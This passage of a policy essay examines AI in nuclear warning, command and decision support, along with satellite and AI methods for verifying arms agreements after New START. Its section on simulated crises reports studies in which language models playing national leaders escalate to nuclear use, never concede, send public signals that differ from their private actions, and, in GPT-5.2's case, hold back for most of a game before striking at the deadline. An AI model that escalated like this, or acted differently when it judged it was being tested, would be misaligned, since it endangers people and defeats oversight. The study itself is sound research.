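Unlike the think tanks, Pugwash and IPPNW face little risk of direct censorship by an arms company. Funders such as Carnegie Corporation do not make missiles, and companies that do are unlikely to fund a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. The networks' meetings are not entirely free of defence money, however. ANU describes the research behind Toni Erskine's talk at Castel Gandolfo as "Defence-funded". The funding does not make the talk wrong, but any account of who paid for the ideas should include it.

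Perspective filtering applies to foundations too. A foundation that funds research on the dangers of new technology will probably receive more applications from people who think the technology is dangerous, and a researcher who concludes that the danger is small weakens the case for the next grant. Pugwash's tradition of debunking exaggerated threats helps counter this, as does physics that anyone can check, such as the calculations showing how poorly magnetic sensors perform at long range. Claims about how AI will affect a leader's judgement are much harder for outsiders to check, so a funder's preferences could influence them more.

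Dependence on a few donors also affects which work gets done. Carnegie Corporation supports Pugwash's fellow, has made a grant to U.S. Pugwash and has its logo on the Chicago assembly's website. If Carnegie changed its priorities, Pugwash could still invite twenty specialists to Rome for a day, but might have nobody to turn their suggestions into the practical proposals they asked for.

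## What the analyses say about AI in warning and command, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the military had started planning a response. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, and the military planned to intercept the ship by force. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes the report as "entirely false".

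The case did not involve nuclear command, and nobody can know whether intercepting the ship would have led to war, although Biddle's headline implies that it would have. But people were in charge at every stage. An analyst decided to use the software and officers made plans based on its output, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

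Specialists on nuclear command were already worried about failures of this kind. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for NTI. Their paper, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, reports a concern that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because new technology can corrupt the information that human relies on. Participants in Pugwash's Rome consultation feared that software would also frame the options and use up the time for thought.

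The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a round table of more than 60 people in Washington in February 2026, where time was the main worry. One panellist argued that responding slowly to a crisis can calm it, because messages between governments pass through people who can hesitate. All three documents record what informed people expect, and none reports an experiment or a consensus.

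The Rome participants said meaningful human control would require decision-makers to understand the system and be able to challenge its output. Decision-makers would also need assessments from other sources, and enough time and authority to reject the system's recommendation. According to Pugwash, a person who merely approves a recommendation at the end of the process may have only "nominal" control.

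A hypothetical example shows why independent assessments matter. Suppose a program gives dangerously wrong advice in one case out of 100. An officer with a separate source of information notices nine out of ten of these errors, so one error in every 1,000 cases goes unnoticed. An officer who sees only the program's own summary notices one in ten, so nine errors in every 1,000 cases go unnoticed, even though both arrangements have a human in the loop.

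Automation bias makes errors harder to notice. Shaw and colleagues describe how a language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing almost instantly. A president who reads it may assume that it reflects careful judgement by subordinates. Staff who hand routine work to software may also lose the skills needed to check it. The Rome participants thought the greatest danger might come from human and machine weaknesses combined, since software can reinforce what its users already believe when they are under too much pressure to notice.

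### Detecting a launch

Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, wrote a background paper for the Washington round table. He accepts that AI could raise a false alarm, but thinks the risk is probably modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force remove false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such a program might have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, although an ordinary error check could do that too.

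AI could also combine more kinds of evidence. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Long suggests including information about an enemy's readiness and patrol patterns. Software could then consider whether an attack was plausible, as Petrov did in 1983. But a rival might have raised its readiness out of fear, and the software would then treat a false alarm as more credible in the middle of a crisis.

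Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Shaw and colleagues say that developers would need synthetic data, which algorithms generate to represent events that have never happened. One of their interviewees urged great care with such data. Synthetic attacks reflect what their designers think an attack would look like. A program could score very well on them and still fail because its designers had overlooked something, as the designers of the 1960 warning system overlooked the moon.

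Shaw and colleagues also propose a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote on whether a warning was real. This would protect against an error in only one model, but it would help much less if developers had trained all the models on the same synthetic attacks, just as a second detector adds little when it shares software with the first.

### Working out what it means

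A radar can show that a missile is rising, but not whether the launch is an attack, a test or a mistake. Shaw and colleagues expect analysing more data from more sources to give deeper insight into an adversary's intentions. But Lin, a Stanford University researcher, told Pugwash's members in November 2025 that AI is unlikely to make anyone more confident about intent.

Lin's position is stronger. Analysts can eventually find out whether a missile took off, and developers can use the answer to correct their software, but they may never find out what a foreign leader was planning, so they have little to correct it with. Information about those plans may also be missing altogether. One NTI interviewee said that the Covid-19 pandemic had made Russian nuclear decision-making much harder to follow, because Vladimir Putin was afraid of germs and "didn't talk to anyone".

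Lin also argues that AI cannot fix the "test tape" problem, the kind of confusion that caused the November 1979 alarm, because only knowledge from outside the system would reveal that the attack was a test. This seems too strong, because officers exposed that error by checking the sensors' own data, and software could make the same check. The argument is stronger if an enemy feeds consistent false data into the sensors themselves.

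More data would not necessarily help, because some of it may be false and, as Lin points out, the computing problem quickly becomes unmanageable as the quantity grows. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI throughout the command system and beyond it may give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events.

### Planning and advice

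AI already has a role in planning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of the initial sorting of satellite images, which military planners use to choose targets, including nuclear ones. Long wrote in early 2026 that this use of AI had so far produced no risky results and might help prevent mistakes such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

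The war with Iran began later that February, and the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Shanahan, the Pentagon's former AI chief, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. The software may therefore have been less to blame than the shortage of people to check its results, though such a shortage is one of the usual reasons for buying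 the software.

AI could also draw up new nuclear options during a crisis, when none of the prepared plans fits. Long thinks this could be useful, but warns that it could cause trouble if the options come faster than people can choose among them.

An American president facing a nuclear decision has a binder of reference material, known as the Black Book. Long imagines software gradually replacing it. The same pages might first appear on a tablet, and then with links to other databases. Next, the program might use the president's searches to offer information that the president wanted but had not known how to request. Finally, it might recommend courses of action, with points for and against each. Long considers each step potentially reasonable, but probably riskier than the last. Although no step transfers the decision to a machine, the president loses some of the control that the Rome participants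 considered essential once the program starts to choose what the president sees.

An enemy might attack the advice a president receives rather than the computers. Shaw and colleagues describe faked audio or video of a trusted adviser, poisoned data and selective attacks on sensors. An enemy might use these to provoke a mistaken launch, make a president disbelieve a real warning, or create doubt about whether American forces would obey. One fear among the interviewees was "good decisions based on bad information". Several of these methods would work against a president who used no AI at all, so keeping AI out of the command system would not remove the danger.

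### Making the decision and sending the order

The United States and China have rejected the idea of letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Long thinks the idea could still appeal to a government that fears losing its leaders and does not trust its generals. The Soviet government built Perimeter partly because it had no clear line of succession and did not trust its officers enough to delegate the launch decision in advance. A future leader in that position might train a program to imitate the leader's own decisions and leave it in charge. No one knows whether the program could imitate the leader faithfully, and it could be fully tested only after the leader's death.

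Once a president has decided, coded orders go out to American forces by landline and several kinds of radio. If an attack damaged the network, AI could find working routes for the orders, which Long considers one of its less risky uses. AI could also reassign targets. If a missile failed at launch, software could find another to cover the same target and identify the target this would leave uncovered. Long suggests that this might allow a country to keep fewer weapons. But software that redesigned an attack already under way would be changing a decision a person had made, and Long considers this one of the riskier uses. Lin thinks that shortening the delay between order and launch would bring little benefit.

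Outsiders know much more about what AI could do in these systems than about what it does. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but that nuclear uses generally are "taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. This makes a sudden handover of nuclear functions to AI less likely in the near future, but it also means that AI may reach nuclear command indirectly, through ordinary intelligence reports like the one about the Chinese ship.

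### Deciding which uses are acceptable

Lin argues that it is pointless to ask whether AI belongs in nuclear command without specifying the task. Using a spell-checker at a nuclear forces headquarters is harmless, while giving a chatbot the launch codes would be madness. For the many cases in between, Lin offers six conditions that each lower the risk, and a preliminary judgement of how far five parts of nuclear command meet them. In the table, "force management" covers maintenance, logistics and keeping control of the weapons, and "force direction" means sending and carrying out orders.

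| Condition | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are relatively low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses use AI in a similar way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People can check the output against the facts | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
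| Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| There are ways to limit the worst effects of failure | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

The ranking is sensible, but the categories are broad. In Lin's table, situation monitoring leaves time for a person to review the results. That is true of software that tracks troop movements over several weeks, but not of software that reports a missile ten minutes from its target. Lin says the checklist is meant to start a discussion, and that for some uses nobody yet knows enough to judge.

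The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Lin considers a case in which a language model supplies everything on the president's screens. The promise would be kept, but it would not guarantee an appropriate level of human judgement. Lin also observes that policymakers write the rules, while AI is more likely to be introduced by the managers of individual programmes, who see only their own part of the system.

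A government cannot protect its nuclear forces simply by keeping AI out of them. In February 2008 the US Navy used an unmodified ship-based missile, with altered software, as an anti-satellite weapon. Lockheed Martin is now adding AI to Aegis, the combat system that fired it. Lin imagines a future AI-directed launch that a Chinese warning satellite registers as an attack on satellites. That could be highly escalatory even though no nuclear system had used AI. The American promise to keep humans in the loop does not cover anti-satellite weapons.

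### Safeguards

The Rome participants offered several examples of technical protection:

- Stronger authentication would let a recipient confirm that an order or a piece of intelligence came from its supposed source. It would help against a forged voice, but not against an honest analyst who passed on a false report.
- Interlocks would physically or electronically prevent one step until another had happened. An interlock could, for instance, keep a warning program from changing the alert level of any missile until an officer had confirmed the warning separately.
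- Visible and manageable failure modes would make it obvious when a system had stopped working properly. A blank screen is safer than a convincing wrong one.
- Limits on silent software updates would prevent a supplier from changing a program without telling its users. Officers learn from experience what mistakes a program makes, and an unannounced change makes that experience unreliable, along with any earlier test results.

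Limiting updates also delays the security fixes that suppliers deliver through them. A nuclear command would have to test each fix before installing it and accept some exposure to attack in the meantime. The participants also suggested agreements not to attack nuclear command systems and more openness about which functions use AI.

The Federation of American Scientists puts more emphasis on testing. Participants in its round table called AI models "spiky", meaning that they do some tasks very well and fail unexpectedly at others, so a general safety certificate would mean little. The report recommends testing each use separately, including how the software handles deliberate deception and how its performance changes over time. It also recommends testing the people and the software together. AI would be used first for maintenance, logistics and finding software flaws. Officials would have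 to approve and test a program again before anyone could use it for a more sensitive task, so that a tool for sorting pictures did not gradually become a tool for recommending targets.

The people who work with nuclear weapons also need protection. The United States already vets them for reliability, and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in another paper for the round table, recommends extending this programme to take account of AI, because people's behaviour has reportedly changed after they used it. Shaw and colleagues worry that an enemy could use commercial data to identify and deceive thousands of nuclear personnel individually. One of their interviewees, the physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, proposed adding fictitious personnel to commercial databases, so that an attempt to contact one of them would reveal that somebody was targeting the real ones.

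Lin doubts that governments can agree on verifiable limits to AI, because they define it differently and cannot inspect each other's software. Limits on weapons might achieve part of the same purpose. A ban on anti-satellite weapons, on weapons that strike the ground from space, or on submarine missiles that fly a low, fast path to their targets could give leaders more time and so less reason to rely on AI. Such bans would be hard to negotiate, but a rival's sensors can at least observe a missile's flight path.

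### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when the models make the decisions. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the people, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also argues that such studies typically used games too simple for a player's reputation to matter.

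Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words rather than by number. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only the side that had made the move that it was an accident.

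Each model took 14 turns as a leader, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne reports percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of games:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
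| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Eight of the 30 actions involved some concession, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. At most, a losing side reduced its level of violence. Opponents stepped down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The most useful result is that GPT-5.2 escalated more when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a fixed final turn it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. In one of these it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. A tester who tried only the open-ended games might have concluded that the model was safe.

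Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. A side in the games could win by a nuclear strike, whereas a real attacker would have to live with the retaliation. The briefings also described one leader as unpredictable, so some of what looks like a model's personality may have come from its instructions.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that under the accident rule, accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and only after a game had reached the nuclear level. The rule affects the most dramatic finding. In both games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen lesser but still extreme actions, which the rule escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Some of the paper's footnotes contradict the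 main text by describing all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.

Simulations like these can show that a model's behaviour changes sharply with circumstances, or that its actions differ from what it announces. Testers would want to know both before letting it advise anyone. The simulations cannot estimate the chance of a nuclear war, and 21 games would be too few even if the rules were perfect. Testers can easily repeat the games with new models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

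The larger gap is that a game between two programs casts language models as national leaders, a role nobody proposes to give them. More likely, a tired official would read a model's advice with only a few minutes to decide. An experiment on that would give officials with and without AI advice the same crisis and the same deadline, and the advice would be wrong in some cases. It would measure automation bias directly, which the game cannot do.

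### The argument for using AI

Supporters of AI in warning systems point out that existing systems have produced false alarms, some of them caused by people. They argue that AI could improve on this record without being perfect. It could filter out false tracks before they reached a senior officer, detect a failing sensor, and identify a real launch sooner. A leader who received a reliable warning earlier would have more time to consult, and one who trusted the warning system would have less reason to assume the worst.

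The NTI interviewees also suggested that a language model could examine many possible settlements to a crisis and might find one that neither side had thought of. The same methods could improve communication between enemies. Lin, despite his warnings, believes that many uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise are harmless or would strengthen human control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon, despite alarm about the subject at the United Nations and in the US Congress.

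The argument about false alarms is a good one, but it depends on how officers react to having fewer of them. Suppose a warning system produces ten serious false alarms a year, and officers wrongly believe one in 1,000. That amounts to one disastrous mistake a century. Then AI reduces the alarms to one a year, and the officers come to trust the system so much that they believe one false alarm in 50. That doubles the rate to one disastrous mistake every 50 years. These figures are invented, and training might keep the officers sceptical, but the example illustrates why the Federation of American Scientists wants to test the people and the software together.

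Automation may make a nuclear threat more believable. If two countries can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so the other side may doubt it. The long tradition of not using nuclear weapons adds to that doubt. A machine that would fire without further human approval removes the chance that the leader will lose heart. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea with British members of parliament and members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

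The same logic could apply to defence. Lowther and McGiffin want an automated American counterpart to Perimeter that would deter a nuclear attack on Washington.

Schwartz and Horowitz call automated threats incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them, but they fear that governments will find them tempting. In their example, the aggressor benefits. The researchers had told respondents how the system worked, an advantage that a real government would lack. Russia would have to convince NATO that its machine was real and that nobody in Moscow would switch it off. The threat would lose much of the force that automation gives it if Russia could switch the machine off, but if Russia could not, a false alarm might start an unwanted war.

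Automation makes a country safer only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than it raises the yearly chance of an accidental launch. Nobody knows either number. A survey can suggest that automation would strengthen a threat, but it can't measure how often the machine would be wrong, and the history of warning computers gives little reason to believe that errors would be rare.

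In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) urge caution about the AI that exists now. Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for research on how people judge risk, and Lin argue that AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up a spiral of escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Their argument is closer to the view that humans might start a nuclear war than the two titles suggest, because in both accounts a person makes the fatal decision.

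Supporters of AI could argue that it sorts information well, so it should reduce the flood. They are probably right about radar tracks, because engineers can test how often a program discards a real missile. The argument is much less convincing for a briefing on what an enemy wants, because a short summary has to leave something out, and a president with six minutes to decide will not have time to ask what was omitted.

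## AI and sensors for checking arms agreements, 2024 to 2026

The Federation of American Scientists also counts sorting satellite images and some kinds of help with verification among the lower-risk uses of AI. When it published that advice in March 2026, the United States and Russia no longer had a treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals.

### How New START ended

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. On some, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads by the bumps under a cover on its front section. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status.

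The United States and Russia halted inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and in February 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States then withheld its own data. Still, the State Department said in January 2025 that it had high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. This is the best evidence that a country can do much of the checking from a distance. But the assessment covers only large-scale cheating, and the department could draw on every kind of secret intelligence as well as images.

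In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the New START limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted a new and better treaty instead, and that Russia promised to respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. In July a Russian envoy said that Washington had not announced any increase in warheads but was ready to load spare ones onto its missiles, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). Pugwash's leaders argue in *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026) that the treaty's end also "lifted a normative lid" for other nuclear-armed states.

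DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that by late September the United States and Russia still had not begun talks, which the Kremlin's spokesman said should have started "yesterday". On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

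### Opening silos for the satellites

Three months before the treaty expired, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed a way to check its limits without sending anyone to Russia. Igor Morić is a physicist at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, and Matt Korda tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists. Zia Mian, who directs the Princeton program, commented on a draft, and the Carnegie Corporation and one other foundation paid for the work.

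Arms treaties have long relied on "national technical means", chiefly spy satellites, and on a promise not to interfere with them. The two superpowers kept to the unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 until 1986 mainly on this basis. Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which each side would actively show its weapons to the other's satellites. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal arrangement, and would work roughly as follows:

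1. Both governments reaffirm the old limits and resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons. They also give notice before loading a missile into a silo.
2. The inspecting side picks a silo or a submarine in port and names a short period when its satellite will pass over.
3. The host opens the silo door or the submarine's hatches. It can make the picture easier to read by painting the missile's cover, lighting the silo or putting a radar reflector in an empty one. To show how many warheads a missile carries, the crew removes its nose cover and exposes the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.
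4. Bombers and truck-mounted launchers carry painted codes. Radar satellites watch the air bases day and night, and AI software finds the aircraft, sorts them by type and counts the nuclear bombers. When the sky is clear, the system directs a sharper camera to read the codes, which inspectors compare with the declared list.
5. If the numbers disagree, the inspecting side raises the matter in a joint commission like the one that New START provided. NTI counts the loss of that channel among the costs of the treaty's end.

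Suppose Russia has declared 12 bombers at a base and the software finds 13. An analyst would first check whether the extra one was a transport plane. If it was a bomber, Russia might explain that it was visiting for repairs, and offer another display. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate a better sign of cheating than what inspectors usually find on a visit. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could publish commercial satellite pictures without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

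The inspecting side needs to check only a sample of missiles, as long as the host can't predict which ones it will choose. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on 20 of its 400 missiles. If the inspecting side chooses ten missiles at random, it has about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. With 40 displays, the chance is about 88 per cent. Displays disturb a base less than a team of inspectors does, so an agreement could allow more of them. They are less effective against minor cheating: if only two missiles carried extra warheads, 40 displays would have a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

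Publishing the evidence may be harder than the plan suggests. Commercial satellites can show details about 30 centimetres across. In one such picture of open submarine hatches, the bumps inside could be missiles or protective water seals. American spy satellites see details of 10 centimetres or less, as outsiders learned in 2019 when Trump posted one of their pictures online. For now, the government would often want to keep secret a picture sharp enough to settle a dispute. Commercial cameras are improving, and in 2021 the American company Albedo obtained a licence to sell pictures showing details of 10 centimetres.

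Morić and Korda claim that satellites could provide as much transparency as New START's inspections did, but elsewhere they accept that their system would at first be less likely to detect cheating. The second statement is easier to defend, especially for warheads.

### Warheads in storage

A satellite can't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a dummy of the same shape. New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, much as the scientists on the *Slava* had used one to identify a warhead. Detectors can't do this from orbit, so a display of re-entry vehicles shows only the largest number of warheads a missile could be carrying. That number is still useful, because a country gains little by passing off dummies as real warheads.

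Warheads that are not on missiles are a much bigger problem. New START did not limit warheads in storage or those for short-range weapons. Morić and Korda cite estimates that the United States has about 200 short-range nuclear weapons and Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, called Russia's lead an "intolerable disadvantage" the day after the treaty expired. The satellite plan is therefore weakest on the weapons that Washington most wants a new treaty to cover.

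Morić and Korda suggest monitoring stored warheads by using radar satellites to watch the access roads. On each pass, a satellite records how the returning radar waves line up. Two recordings match closely if the ground has not changed. Wheels that disturb the surface between passes spoil the match, so a truck's tracks can show up even if no satellite captured the truck. AI would search the recordings and alert inspectors to unusual activity. The host could make traffic easier to detect by covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, which a truck would drag out of place. It could also put concrete blocks in front of the bunkers, so that it would have to bring in heavy equipment before removing anything.

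All this could reveal that something had left a bunker, but not how many warheads the bunker had held. Inspectors might visit places declared empty and confirm that they were, and satellites could then watch for new construction. Morić and Korda admit that a country could still move a few weapons unnoticed, but they argue that a hidden stockpile large enough to matter would need fences and bunkers recognisable from space.

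### How well the methods work

Human analysts have made the most impressive discoveries from satellite pictures so far. In 2021, researchers using public information found 320 new missile silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Silos are the easiest case, though, because digging one the size of an American Minuteman silo produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and builders usually work far from cities. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass overhead more often than that have a good chance of seeing it.

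The evidence for AI is weaker. Morić and Korda show software picking out and classifying aircraft in radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, but give no error rate. The images are from 2020, and nobody at the base was trying to fool that particular program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, already uses repeated radar images to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites.

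Pugwash wrote in its summary of the Rome consultation that AI could help identify possible nuclear tests, but gave no performance figures. Seismic monitoring already distinguishes most explosions from earthquakes, so AI would be most useful for very small events, whose signals can disappear in background noise. Training it would be difficult because countries have carried out few tests in recent decades, and a program trained on data from one site may misjudge events at another with different rock.

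The Arms Control Association reports that the United States has accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and that officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the accusation. China would be unlikely to accept it just because an American program had labelled a tremor an explosion.

The Rome participants also mentioned the chain of custody, an unbroken record of where a warhead has been, from the missile to the workshop that takes it apart. Without one, a country could swap the warhead for a dummy on the way. For *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (2024), Pomper, Moon and colleagues spent four years working out what tracking warheads would require. Morić and Korda cite this study when they suggest putting sensors on the equipment that lifts and carries warheads, and that equipment would have to stay within agreed areas. AI might compare photographs of a seal taken months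 apart, or search camera footage for signs of tampering. But if a camera failed for an hour, AI could not repair the broken chain, because the warhead might have been swapped in that time.

### Deceiving the software

A country can deceive an image classifier by changing what the camera sees. It might put an inflatable missile in an empty silo or cover a real missile. It could also paint a pattern that means nothing to a person but makes the software misidentify the object. Participants in RAND's workshops discussed this weakness in 2017. During verification, the host country has an advantage because it prepares the scene and knows roughly when the picture will be taken.

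A simpler way to cheat would be to duplicate the painted codes. A country with five more bombers than allowed could paint them with the codes of five others and never display two aircraft with the same code at once. Software that only read codes would not detect this, so inspectors would have to count the aircraft at every base at about the same time.

Slower deception might be harder to detect, because software that looks for unusual activity has to learn what is usual. A country could send heavy trucks to a warhead store every week for a year, until the software classified them as routine, and then use the same trucks to remove warheads. Morić and Korda expect an abnormal amount of "maintenance" to reveal such a scheme, but a government could gradually raise the normal amount first.

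For these reasons the Rome participants wanted inspectors to understand where the data came from, how the software analysed it, how uncertain the result was and how a state might have misled the software. This knowledge can expose a program that works for the wrong reason. One that appears to recognise bombers might have learned only where they usually park, and would fail if the air force moved them. Explanations also matter in the joint commission. If a program reports only a 93 per cent probability of a violation, the members cannot argue about the underlying data, as Soviet and American scientists could in 1959 when they disagreed over which seismic readings to leave out.

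If the software is open, however, a country can test disguises on its own copy until one works. To avoid this, each side might use private software to decide where to look, and base any complaint on images and methods that both accept.

### Counting launchers and targeting them

Pictures that let an inspector count launchers can also help an attacker, as the Rome participants warned, but the danger depends on the weapon. Silos can't move, and under New START each side gave the other the coordinates of its missile bases. An attacker would therefore learn little from a picture of an open silo, except perhaps which silos are empty and not worth a warhead. Truck-mounted missiles and submarines depend on hiding, so showing them is more dangerous for their owner.

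Agreed timing offers truck-mounted launchers the best protection. Under the plan, launchers could show their markings only at base, and crews could cover or remove the markings before going on patrol. A picture taken at the base is soon out of date once a truck drives off, but a rival with enough satellites of its own could keep watching and follow the truck. Agreed timing limits only what the display reveals, so a truck's safety on patrol still depends on its ability to hide. An agreement would therefore have to specify which ways of hiding are allowed and which would break the promise not to interfere with satellites.

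Lowering the resolution of satellite images works badly between the largest powers, because a government with sharper cameras can ignore the blurred images. Blurring would also make it harder to see whether a silo is loaded. It might offer some protection against countries that rely on shared or purchased images. Those countries could also benefit from a display meant for another country, since every satellite overhead can see an open silo. Morić and Korda propose keeping the time secret and the display short, which should stop an occasional buyer of images from seeing it, but not a country that photographs the base many times a day.

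The third remedy is to share data only with the host's consent. This works well for information that satellites can't collect, such as a signal from a sensor on a bunker door, but withholding consent can't conceal what a rival already has in satellite images.

Even an agreed display can help an attacker later, because it provides a picture of a launcher that the owner has confirmed is genuine. The inspecting side could use such pictures to train a program to find launchers in a war. Holding displays only at the base would help a little, since a launcher under trees looks different from one on concrete. A promise to delete the pictures would be almost impossible to check.

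The added danger is probably small compared with the benefit for the United States and Russia, which have photographed each other's bases for decades. Morić and Korda write that without limits the two countries could double their deployed warheads within a few years, and a government that can't count its rival's warheads may plan for the worst. China has more to lose, because it keeps the size and location of its forces secret and has far fewer weapons than either country. Morić and Korda think China may become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. If they are right, better American tracking of Chinese missile trucks would make China less willing to display them.

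## Treaty conferences and UN votes, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, governments without nuclear missiles voted, issued declarations and commissioned studies, though only governments that own such missiles can open their silos to a rival's satellites. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) also gave scientists an official role in the work.

### The ban treaty's scientific advisers

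The idea of a Scientific Advisory Group (SAG) came from scientists. In *The Scientific Advisory Group*, the group's co-chairs, Lewis and Mian (2025), trace the idea to a 2019 proposal by Princeton researchers, including Mian. The group's creation does well on the four questions used to judge the Cold War scientists. The proposal came three years before the treaty's members approved the group, it is in print and dated, and Mian made the case to governments in person. The main doubt is whether diplomats would have wanted such a group anyway, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already had a scientific board they could copy.

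Lewis and Mian say the chemical weapons board is particularly important for countries without easy access to specialists. The same ought to be true of the TPNW, because none of its members has nuclear weapons and few probably have many people who understand how the weapons and their command systems work.

The SAG reports on relevant science to each meeting of the treaty's members, helps them build their own expertise, and assesses methods for carrying out the treaty when they ask. It can also suggest subjects to advise them on, including the risks of nuclear weapons, so it can study AI without waiting for a request.

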